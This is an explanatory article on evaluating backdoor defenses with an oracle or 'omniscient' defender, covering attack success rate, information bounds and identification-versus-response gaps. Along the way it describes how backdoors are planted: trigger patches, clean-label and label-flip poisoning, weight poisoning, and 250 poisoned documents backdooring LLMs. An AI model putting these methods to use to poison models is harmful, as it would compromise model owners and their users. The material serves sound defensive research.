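# Evaluating backdoor defenses with an omniscient defender: what perfect knowledge of the poison shows and what it does not

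## Backdoor attacks, backdoor defenses and the omniscient defender

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or the training procedure, or by editing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A backdoor defense is a method for preventing, detecting or removing backdoors.

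An omniscient defender is a hypothetical defender with information that no real defender has, such as the exact list of corrupted training samples. Researchers sometimes test a defense with this information to measure one part of the defense while holding another part fixed.

### Triggers and poison

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a much-copied image example. Gu and colleagues trained a network to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and the answer "speed limit" is the target behaviour. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%,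 against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have accepted it. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

For text, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger and gibberish as the target behaviour. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Language models trained on enough of these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

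The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or inserted. If the training set has $N$ samples and $P$ is the set of poisoned ones, the rate is

$$\rho = \frac{|P|}{N}.$$

Experiments on images often poison a few percent of the training data or less. The poisoning rate does not always predict how strong an attack will be. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the attack was similarly successful on both.

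Gu's stop signs are an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the label as well as the image. The wrong labels can reveal the poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the set's 100 poisoned images were among the 300 most suspicious, where a person could spot the wrong labels.

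In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned sample looks correctly labelled to a human. The simplest method, adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got above 50% attack success for only one class. The network can recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images slightly harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either with small adversarial perturbations or by using a generative model to shift each image partway towards another class. The labels remain plausible, and the trigger becomes the easiest feature to learn.

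Another attack, FLIP, changes labels but leaves every image unaltered. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. With 3% of the labels flipped, the trained network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, although no training image contained the trigger. A "poisoned sample" therefore has to mean any sample the attacker altered or inserted, whether or not the trigger is visible in it.

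Some attacks leave no poisoned samples for the victim to find. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) put the backdoor into the weights of a language model that a user would download and then fine-tune, meaning train further on a smaller dataset of the user's own. After the model was fine-tuned on clean data, adding the rare string "cf" to a negative film review still made the model classify it as positive.

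### Measuring the attack

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true label and $y_t$ for the attacker's target label. The attack success rate (ASR), in the form that Turner and colleagues give it, is

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = y_t \;\middle|\; y \neq y_t \,\right],$$

the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right:

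$$\text{CA} = \Pr\left[\, f(x) = y \,\right].$$

An attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants a low ASR without giving up much clean accuracy.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR without the condition $y \neq y_t$. For a perfect classifier that has ten equally common classes and ignores the trigger, dropping this condition raises the ASR from zero to 10%, because a tenth of the test inputs belong to the target class and the model classifies them correctly.

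The same measures apply to generated text once the evaluator defines success. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. The ASR was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched, and clean accuracy was the percentage of untriggered outputs that did not.

Even with the right formula, a model with no backdoor usually has an ASR above zero, called the clean-model baseline, because some of its ordinary mistakes fall in the target class. Dey and Islam measured a baseline of 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats. In the film-review task of Kurita and colleagues, a clean model had an ASR of 4.2%. An ASR of 6% after a defense is therefore about the same as a clean model's for dogs and cats, but for trucks and deer it means that some of the backdoor remains.

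### Where the backdoor sits, and when a defense can act

The image models above are convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter's pattern. The resulting map of where a filter's pattern occurs is called a channel. A layer has many filters, each producing one channel, and the next layer combines these channels to detect more complex patterns. The handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used in a preliminary experiment has 16 channels in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second.

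Backdoors can occupy identifiable places in this structure. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that appeared to respond only to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons (single cells of these maps) that were active if and only if the trigger was present. They then multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 and retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The multiplication lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. An attacker who knows where the backdoor is can therefore strengthen it, and a defender with the same knowledge could try to weaken it, which is the idea behind pruning, the removal of selected channels.

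What a defender can do depends on when they get involved. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 defense papers, sort defenses into three stages:

- Before training, the defender has the dataset and can inspect, repair or delete samples.
- During training, the defender also controls the procedure and can change it so that the poison has less effect.
- After training, the defender has a finished model to examine and modify, often with no access to the data that produced it.

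Someone who downloads poisoned weights like those Kurita and colleagues made can defend only at the last stage, because searching their own data for poison would turn up nothing.

### Finding the corruption and undoing it

At any of these stages, a defense has to find what the attacker corrupted (samples, a trigger, some channels) and undo the effect on the model. For training data, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes these as separate steps, in which the defender first detects the poisoned samples, then removes them and trains a new model on the remaining data. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) addresses only detection, on the grounds that accurately identifying and removing the poison would mitigate the threat. Some training-time defenses combine the two steps in one procedure,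 though an evaluator can often still separate them by supplying a correct list of poisoned samples.

Poison is hard to find because the defender knows so little about it. The defender in *SCR* (2026), which is fairly typical, has the whole training set, full control over training and a small set of trusted samples, but does not know whether there is any poison, let alone how much, what type, what trigger it uses or which class it targets.

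In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that missing information is not the only difficulty, because detection is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every existing defense, they argue, makes such assumptions, openly or not. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels correct. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Adding a tennis ball to a picture similarly pulls the prediction towards "tennis ball", even when nobody has tampered with the training data, because ImageNet already contains a "tennis ball" class. A defender therefore cannot tell from the data alone that the hat is malicious. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, which samples count as poisoned depends partly on what the attacker did, which an evaluator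 who planted the poison knows for certain.

A high score for detecting poisoned samples, at least on the measure papers usually use, does not guarantee a safe model either. On the dog-and-cat task, Dey and Islam ranked training labels by suspicion with Confident Learning, a published method for finding label errors, and with their own check. They deleted the same number of images under each ranking and retrained. Confident Learning had a slightly better AUROC (0.959 against 0.951), which is the probability that a random poisoned sample ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one. But the ASR after retraining was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with their own check. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 samples, while deletion affects only those ranked most suspicious.

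### The defender who already knows

An omniscient defender is given the truth about some stated part of the attack by the evaluator and does the rest of the defense by ordinary means. The name is descriptive and not an established term. Papers more often write "oracle" or "full knowledge", and oracle defenders already appear in work on data poisoning from 2017.

A report that calls a defender "omniscient" needs to specify what the defender knows, because papers use the word "oracle" for very different amounts of help. *TraceGuard* (2026), on filtering poison from image-text datasets, includes an oracle that knows only the poison rate, so it knows how many samples to delete but not which ones. In one comparison, this oracle left an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.33%, while better sample selection left 4.40%. In another, knowing the rate was enough to reduce the ASR to 0.01%. The oracle in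 *Phantom Transfer* (2026) knows the attack's exact mechanism and target but still has to search for the poisoned samples.

An omniscient defender cannot exist, but simulating one can help explain why a real defense fails, as an experiment by Dey and Islam shows. They tested a check that compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Using the internal features of the poisoned model, it did barely better than chance on the dog-and-cat task (AUROC 0.546). Such features might be bad for finding wrong labels in general, or the poison might have spoiled them. So they trained the same network on the correct labels, which no defender would have, and ran the same check on its features. The AUROC rose to 0.995, which ruled out the first explanation. They call this version a control and not a defense, since anyone who had the correct labels would have nothing to audit.

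The omniscient defender is easy to confuse with the perfect-knowledge attacker, a more familiar figure in computer security. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines this attacker as one who knows which detector protects a model, including the detector's parameters, and tries to fool both the model and the detector. The paper studies small perturbations of inputs at test time, not backdoors. On images of handwritten digits, one detector caught 98.5% of attacks by an adversary unaware of it, but an adversary who knew about it succeeded every time. The usage has carried over to poisoning, as in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), where "perfect knowledge" also describes an attacker who knows the defense.

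A test is harder for the defender when the attacker knows the defense, and easier when the defender knows the poison. Both can be true in the same test. An attacker who knows the detector may craft samples that evade it, but can't hide them from an evaluator who recorded which samples were poisoned. Such an attacker could still try to make the damage hard to undo.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains an image classifier on 50,000 images. An attacker has added a small square to 500 of them and changed their labels to the target class, so this is dirty-label poisoning at a rate of 1%. With no defense, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, is 98%. A model trained without the poison has an ASR of 2% because of ordinary errors. The backdoor therefore adds 96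 percentage points, and a defense that lowers the ASR to 2% has removed its whole measured effect.

Suppose a defense brings the ASR down to 40%. Its detector may have missed many of the 500 images, and the model learned the backdoor from those. Or the detector may have found all 500, but the step meant to erase their influence failed. The score is 40% either way, so it doesn't show whether the defense needs a better detector or a better repair step. Giving the defender the correct list of 500 images rules out the first explanation. Any remaining ASR above 2% must then have some other cause, and the score no longer measures how well the defense finds the poison.

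## When a perfect-knowledge result bounds other defenses and when it does not

Suppose a defender who has the correct list of poisoned images still leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 35%. If that is the lowest ASR that any use of the list can achieve, a defender without the list can't do better, since knowing less can hardly help. But if the evaluator tested only one particular way of using the list, a defender without it might still reach a lower ASR.

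### Why knowing more cannot hurt

Write $I$ for the information a defender has and $A$ for the set of responses the defender can carry out, such as deleting samples and retraining, or pruning channels. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks a response for each thing the defender might learn. The response produces a model, and the model has a loss $\ell$. For backdoors the loss can be the ASR if the model keeps some minimum clean accuracy, and 100% if it does not. Without the accuracy condition the problem is trivial, because a model that never outputs the target class has an ASR of zero. The lowest average loss the defender can reach is

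$$V(I, A) = \min_{\pi:\, I \to A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(\pi(I)) \,\right],$$

where the average runs over the attacks the defender might face and over the randomness of training.

$V$ cannot rise when $A$ grows, because the policy that was best before is still available. It cannot rise when $I$ grows either, because a defender with extra information can ignore it and carry on as before. Now let $I^*$ be perfect knowledge, $I$ what a real defender knows, and $d$ any real defense that uses $I$ and picks its response from $A$. Then

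$$V(I^*, A) \;\le\; V(I, A) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(d) \,\right].$$

The first inequality holds because $I^*$ contains $I$, and the second because $d$ is one of the policies that the minimum in $V(I, A)$ ranges over. So no defender with less information and the same available responses can do better than the best omniscient defender.

"More information" has an exact meaning here. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) reviews a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. In the finite case, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone holding the first could produce the second by processing it, perhaps with added noise, without looking at the truth again. A detector's list of suspects is a garbling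 of the true list in this sense, because a defender who has the training data and the true list can also run the detector.

Many pairs of sources have no such order. In the FLIP attack, which alters only labels, the true list of altered samples does not reveal the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger and one who knows the list each know something the other doesn't, so neither defender's result is a lower bound for the other's.

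In other attacks the list does reveal the trigger, at least to a defender with enough computing power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for poison that works only through the labels of training examples drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A defender with full access to the model, and with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from such examples, so the defender can run the same procedure and query the resulting model.

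Kaneko also tested the idea on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the key was designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result covers only reconstructing the rule, not removing the behaviour. It also assumes the defender already has the labelled examples, and getting them may be the hard part for a real defender.

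The argument that extra information is harmless also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel recount a card game in which this assumption fails. One player guesses the colour of a card aloud, then a second player guesses. If their guesses match, each gets $2. If they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player contradicts the first and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a related case in which a player does worse by seeing an opponent's move, in games where moving first is an advantage.

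An evaluator avoids this problem by planting the poison before varying what the defender knows, because the attack then stays the same. Extra information is also harmless in zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. Both conditions may fail when an attacker adapts to the defender and also has another goal, such as staying hidden.

### Why a tested oracle can lose to a real defense

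An experiment does not measure $V(I^*, A)$. It measures the loss of one omniscient defender, which lies at or above the floor. The loss of a real defense lies at or above the floor too, so the inequalities do not say which of the two is lower. For a measured oracle score to serve as a floor for a rival defense, four conditions have to hold:

- The oracle knows, or could compute, everything the rival knows.
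- The rival's responses all belong to $A$.
- The response the evaluator tested is the best one in $A$, or close to it.
- Both scores come from the same attacks and average over enough training runs.

Deleting known poisoned samples is not necessarily the best response, because training on a triggered image with its true label teaches the network that the trigger does not predict the target class. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) relabels rejected images when the predicted class is confident enough, to counteract poison that its filter misses. Its results are sensitive to the confidence threshold. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) returns filtered images to the class they came from, which takes no extra computation once the defender has identified that class. In the running example, deletion would leave 49,500 images, none with the square.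 Correct relabelling would keep all 50,000, including 500 that show the square on objects outside the target class.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) comes close to testing, with perfect knowledge, how much this matters in practice. Its defense, HARVEY, trains a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible, then uses that model to recognise poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, HARVEY caught 99.7% of the poison on average over six attacks, and 100% (to two decimals) for a BadNets-style patch.

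Deleting every image HARVEY rejected left an ASR of 0.56% for the patch and 1.22% for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried keeping the rejected images for semi-supervised training, which can learn from images without using their labels. That lowered the ASR to 0.07% for the patch and 0.48% for WaNet. HARVEY had rejected many clean images along with the poison, so some of the gain may come from restoring the clean ones. The training also took six times as long, which Zhao and Wressnegger judged too long for a slight improvement.

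*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) tests relabelling more directly. Its defense, MeCa, trains a model on the images it considers clean, uses that model to relabel the suspected poison, and then fine-tunes the model on the clean and relabelled images together. Over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 0.33% to 0.03%, while accuracy rose from 84.29% to 86.65%.

The drop in average ASR comes entirely from one clean-label attack, SIG, whose ASR fell from 2.64% to 0.22%. The other seven attacks were already at 0.00%. SIG's images had correct labels from the start, so correcting wrong labels cannot explain the drop. *Mellivora Capensis* suggests instead that a model that has already learned the task is hard to backdoor. Both experiments support the view that deletion need not be the best response. But with so little ASR left to remove, they cannot show how large the difference might be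 when a defense is performing poorly.

Another defense can also beat an oracle by doing something the oracle could not, which usually means using extra clean data. In the comparisons in *Mellivora Capensis*, the defenses that fine-tune or prune a finished model had 2,000 reserved clean images, while MeCa had none. An oracle that can only delete samples from the poisoned dataset sets no floor for a defender who can also train on 2,000 trusted images, because that defender has a larger set of responses than the oracle's set $A$.

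The extra data may help little. Plain fine-tuning on those 2,000 images left an average ASR of 92.6% over five attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5% for MeCa. But an evaluator cannot know this in advance, and the simplest remedy is to give the oracle the same clean data as the defenses it is compared with.

Chance also affects the results, since two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ. When *Mellivora Capensis* applied MeCa to a dataset with no poison, the ASR was 0.66%, higher than on most of the poisoned datasets. If one run of an oracle leaves an ASR of 35% and one run of a rival leaves 33%, the evaluator should repeat both before concluding that the rival did better than the oracle.

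### An oracle that knows the true class centres

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, used an oracle explicitly as a bound. They studied poisoning without a trigger, where the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes, so the loss is the ordinary test error. The attacker knows the clean data and the defense, and adds poisoned points to the training set. The defender removes every point outside a "feasible set" and trains a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) on the rest.

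Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feasible set. In a fixed defense, the set does not depend on the poison. A filter that accepts only documents made of approved words is fixed, and so is an oracle that uses the true distribution of the data. In a data-dependent defense, the defender computes the set from the training data, including the poison. Defenders can do this in practice, but it lets the attacker influence the filter.

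Their filters use the centroid of each class, meaning the average of its points. Write $\mu_y$ for the centroid of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ for that of the other class. The sphere defense keeps a point $x$ with label $y$ if

$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \le r_y,$$

so it removes points that are too far from their own centroid in any direction. The slab defense keeps the point if

$$\left| \langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle \right| \le s_y,$$

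which measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids. The thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ determine how much data the defender discards. The oracle version applies both filters with the true centroids. It does not know which points are poisoned, so it has much less help than a defender with the true list.

Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that no real defender has the true centroids, but say that analyzing one who does is still worthwhile because "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried."

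They could also go beyond the attacks they tried. Let $D_c$ be the $n$ clean points, $D_p$ the poison that passes the filter, $\hat\theta$ the trained model and $L$ its total loss on a dataset. Individual losses are never negative, so adding the poison's loss can only increase the total:

$$\tfrac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta;\, D_c) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{n} L(\hat\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

Therefore, if an upper limit on the right-hand side holds for all poison that can pass the filter, it also limits the damage to the clean data. The resulting certificate is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that filtering does not change the clean data much.

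The results depended heavily on the dataset. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (1,800 pictures of dogs and fish), no attack pushed the test error above 4% against the oracle, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews to be classified as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle. The reviews have 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to the sentiment, which allows many harmful points that still lie close enough to the centroids to pass the defense.

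Steinhardt and colleagues then replaced the true centroids with ones computed from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify both image datasets as safe. With 30% poison, the attack shifted the centroids, and therefore the filter, which raised the error from about 1% without poison to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that data-dependent filters can fail with far less poison. They tested five filters, which look for points that are far from their centroid, far along the line between centroids, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by a trained model, or outside the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter removed the most anomalous 5% of every class, but 3% poison still raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and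 from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

Older attacks, designed without defenses in mind, failed against the same filters. An evaluator who had tested only those attacks would have thought the filters were good. Koh and colleagues conclude that poisoned points need not look anomalous individually, and that the trained model may fit them well.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines a case between the oracle and the data-dependent filter. The defender computes the centroids from a small clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter, then learns from a stream of examples that may include poison. As in the oracle experiments, the outcome depended on the task. The filters worked well on low-dimensional data with well-separated classes, and less well when the classes were close together in many dimensions. A clean sample can therefore replace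 some of the oracle's knowledge, but on a hard task even the true centroids may not be enough to stop the attack.

### What failure and success imply

If $V(I^*, A)$ is unacceptably high, so is the loss of every defender with less information and the same responses. Better detection cannot make the loss acceptable, so the defender needs a response outside $A$. If $V(I^*, A)$ is low, a defender who knows everything can get an acceptable result, but a real defender might come close to that result or might do no better than with no defense. On MNIST-1-7, the same filter held the error to 4% with the true centroids and let it reach 40% with estimated ones.

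The failure of a defense with perfect knowledge bounds other defenses only if none of them could use that knowledge better. An evaluator can show that a single defense fails with one attack that beats it, but must rule out every response in a class to show that the whole class fails. The IMDB result shows only that sphere and slab filters are weak on those reviews even with perfect centroids, which is a good reason to expect versions with estimated centroids to be weak too. A cleverer use of the true centroids might have done better, and a defender with the list of poisoned points could have deleted them and brought the error back to 12%.

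An evaluator can give the oracle several responses and report the lowest loss among them. This loss is an upper estimate of the floor, and it gets closer as the evaluator tries more responses. Without such a search, it is safer to make a claim only about the tested response, for example that this unlearning method leaves 35% even when it has the right samples.

A low oracle score applies only to the attacks tested. Almost any oracle would have looked good against the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried. The certificates for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish are stronger evidence because they cover every attack that fits their assumptions, but they rely on a simple model whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Steinhardt and colleagues say their upper bounds would not be valid for non-convex losses, which include those of the neural networks in most backdoor research.

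### Splitting the remaining ASR into two gaps

Even when an oracle score bounds nothing, it helps to locate the weakness in a particular defense. Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of 60%. The evaluator replaces its detector with the true list, keeps the response the same, and measures 35%. A clean model has an ASR of 2%. The identification gap is the difference that the true list makes, $60 - 35 = 25$ percentage points. The response gap is what the response leaves behind even with the true list, $35 - 2 = 33$ points. Together they account for all the ASR above the clean-model baseline:

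$$\underbrace{60 - 2}_{58} \;=\; \underbrace{(60 - 35)}_{\text{identification gap: } 25} \;+\; \underbrace{(35 - 2)}_{\text{response gap: } 33}.$$

Here the response to detected poison is a larger problem than detection. Even with a perfect detector, the trigger would still work about a third of the time.

At the other extreme, the attacks of Koh and colleagues only add points, so a defender with the true list could delete them and recover the original dataset exactly. The response gap would be zero, and the whole rise in error (21 percentage points on Enron and 17 on IMDB) would be an identification gap.

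Both gaps depend on the defense's response. The first row of the table below shows the defense just described. The second row, also invented, pairs the same detector with a different response.

| Response | ASR with real detector | ASR with true list | Clean model | Identification gap | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 35% | 2% | 25 points | 33 points |
| Second | 55% | 10% | 2% | 45 points | 8 points |

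The second response is much better with the true list but only slightly better with the real detector, perhaps because it works poorly when the detector misses samples. Subtracting the 25-point improvement from the original 60% would wrongly predict 35%. The second row also shows that 35% is not a floor for defenders in general. A somewhat better detector combined with the second response might leave 20%, which would be consistent with the first row.

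The two runs also need to use the same poison. Steinhardt and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defense, so the difference between 4% and 40% on MNIST-1-7 reflects both the attacker's adjustment and the defender's loss of knowledge. The two figures are a fair comparison of worst cases, but their difference is not an identification gap in the sense used here.

An identification gap can be negative if a flawed list suits the response better than the true one. An ablation by Zhao and Wressnegger suggests how. They replaced the score HARVEY uses to separate poison from clean data with a more common one, which left too few clean images for the final training. The ASR for WaNet still fell from 1.22% to 0.08%, but accuracy also fell, from 93.56% to 84.07%, which would fail a 90% accuracy requirement. For another attack, Blend, the same change raised the ASR from 0.58% to 3.01%. If a negative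 gap persists over repeated runs and both models meet the accuracy requirement, the tested response does not make the best use of the true list, and its score is not a floor.

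## Stating what the defender is told, including what papers leave unsaid

The identification gap compares a real defender with one who has the true list of poisoned samples. The comparison is misleading if the real defender is also given information it would not have in practice. For example, a detector that is told the target class and the number of poisoned images will miss fewer of them than it would without that information, so the measured gap will be too small. The evaluator should therefore start by listing every fact about the attack that each defender receives.

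### What each piece of knowledge makes possible

In the running example, where 500 of 50,000 training images carry a small square and the wrong label, an evaluator could tell the defender any of the following:

| Knowledge | In the running example | What the defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack exists | The dataset contains poison | Justify a defense that would harm a clean model |
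| Poison rate | 1%, or 500 images | Decide how many suspects to delete |
| Target class | The label on the 500 images | Search one class and leave the others alone |
| Description of the attack | Someone pasted a shape on images and changed their labels | Look for images that fit, or rehearse a similar attack |
| Trigger | The square itself | Measure the ASR, train the model to ignore the square, rank channels |
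| Poisoned samples | The list of 500 | Delete, relabel or unlearn them (a partial list allows some of this) |
| Affected channels | A ranking by response to the square | Prune the channels that respond most |

Knowing that an attack exists helps a defender, because some defenses delete data whether or not there is any poison. Spectral Signatures, for example, ranks the images in each class by how unusual their representations are in a trained network. In the experiments of *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, it deleted 15% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 91.3%. On a set of traffic signs, it deleted 39.1%. An evaluation that uses only poisoned datasets does not measure how much data and accuracy are lost when there is no poison.

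Knowing the target class narrows the defender's search for poisoned images. If the running example has ten classes that started with 5,000 images each, the target class now has 5,500, of which 9.1% are poisoned, compared with 1% of the whole dataset. Some real defenders estimate the target class, as the detector proposed in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach* does by checking which class's images fall into two clusters.

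Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, show how much a defense's success can depend on knowing the target label. They tested Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model and then retrains the model to ignore it, against nine attacks. It brought the ASR below 20% for three of them, but two of those three results required giving it "oracular knowledge" of the target label. They mark each such result in their table, so readers can see which successes required the label. For one attack, whose trigger was a yellow triangle and a red square together, the ASR stayed at 99.8% even when Neural Cleanse was given the label.

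A defender with a description oracle may know exactly what the attacker did but be unable to identify any poisoned samples. In *Phantom Transfer*, language-model filters given a description of how the attack worked removed few of the poisoned samples.

A description can also support a defense that never looks for samples. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows the backdoor's purpose, such as making a language model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but not its trigger. The defender first plants a second backdoor with the same purpose and a trigger the defender chooses, then removes this dummy backdoor by training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. Each step used 200 examples in the main experiments.

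The method relies on the two backdoors working in partly the same way inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changed a model's internal activations and compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a code word and a writing style. Some of this similarity may only reflect the backdoors' similar outputs. Still, removing the dummy backdoor substantially lowered the ASR of the unknown one in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. A defender who was wrong about the unknown backdoor's purpose would plant the wrong dummy, and Iwahana and colleagues call knowledge of that purpose an important assumption.

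*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) calls retraining with the original trigger the optimal defense, and presents its own method, which estimates a range of possible triggers, as a substitute. Veldanda and Garg point out that this substitute also requires knowledge of the trigger's size and location. They could not run it on attacks whose trigger moves around or comes in separate pieces, because those triggers have no correct values to supply.

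It is safer to report each item in the table separately than to assign the defender a single "level" of knowledge, because an item does not necessarily include those above it. In the running example, the list of poisoned samples reveals almost everything, since every listed image has both the square and the target label. The trigger reveals the target class, because the defender can add the square to any image and see how the model classifies it. It also reveals the list if the defender can search the data for squares, but the same search would find nothing in the FLIP attack, which alters only labels. A channel ranking shows the defender where in the network to act, but not which samples to delete.

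### The removal count in Spectral Signatures

Papers often grant knowledge without announcing it, and one way is through a number that the defense needs as input. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a method that takes an upper bound $m$ on the number of poisoned samples. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
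2. For each class, record the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of every image, usually from a late layer, and subtract the class average $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score
$$\tau_i = \left(\left(R(x_i) - \bar R\right)\cdot v\right)^2.$$
5. Delete the $1.5\,m$ images with the highest scores from every class, and train a new network on the rest.

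The reasoning is that a trigger is such a good predictor of the target label that the network amplifies it. Poisoned images then form a small group some distance from the clean ones, and the line between the groups becomes the direction of greatest variation. Let $q$ be the poisoned fraction of a class, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average representations of its clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, up to a small share of errors, if

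$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}.$$

The condition requires the averages to be about $7.7\sigma$ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about $24.5\sigma$ apart when 1% is. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less separation, but it suggests why rare poison is harder to find.

On CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned images caused the network to misclassify over 90% of triggered test images. Removal and retraining brought the rate to within one percentage point of a clean model's.

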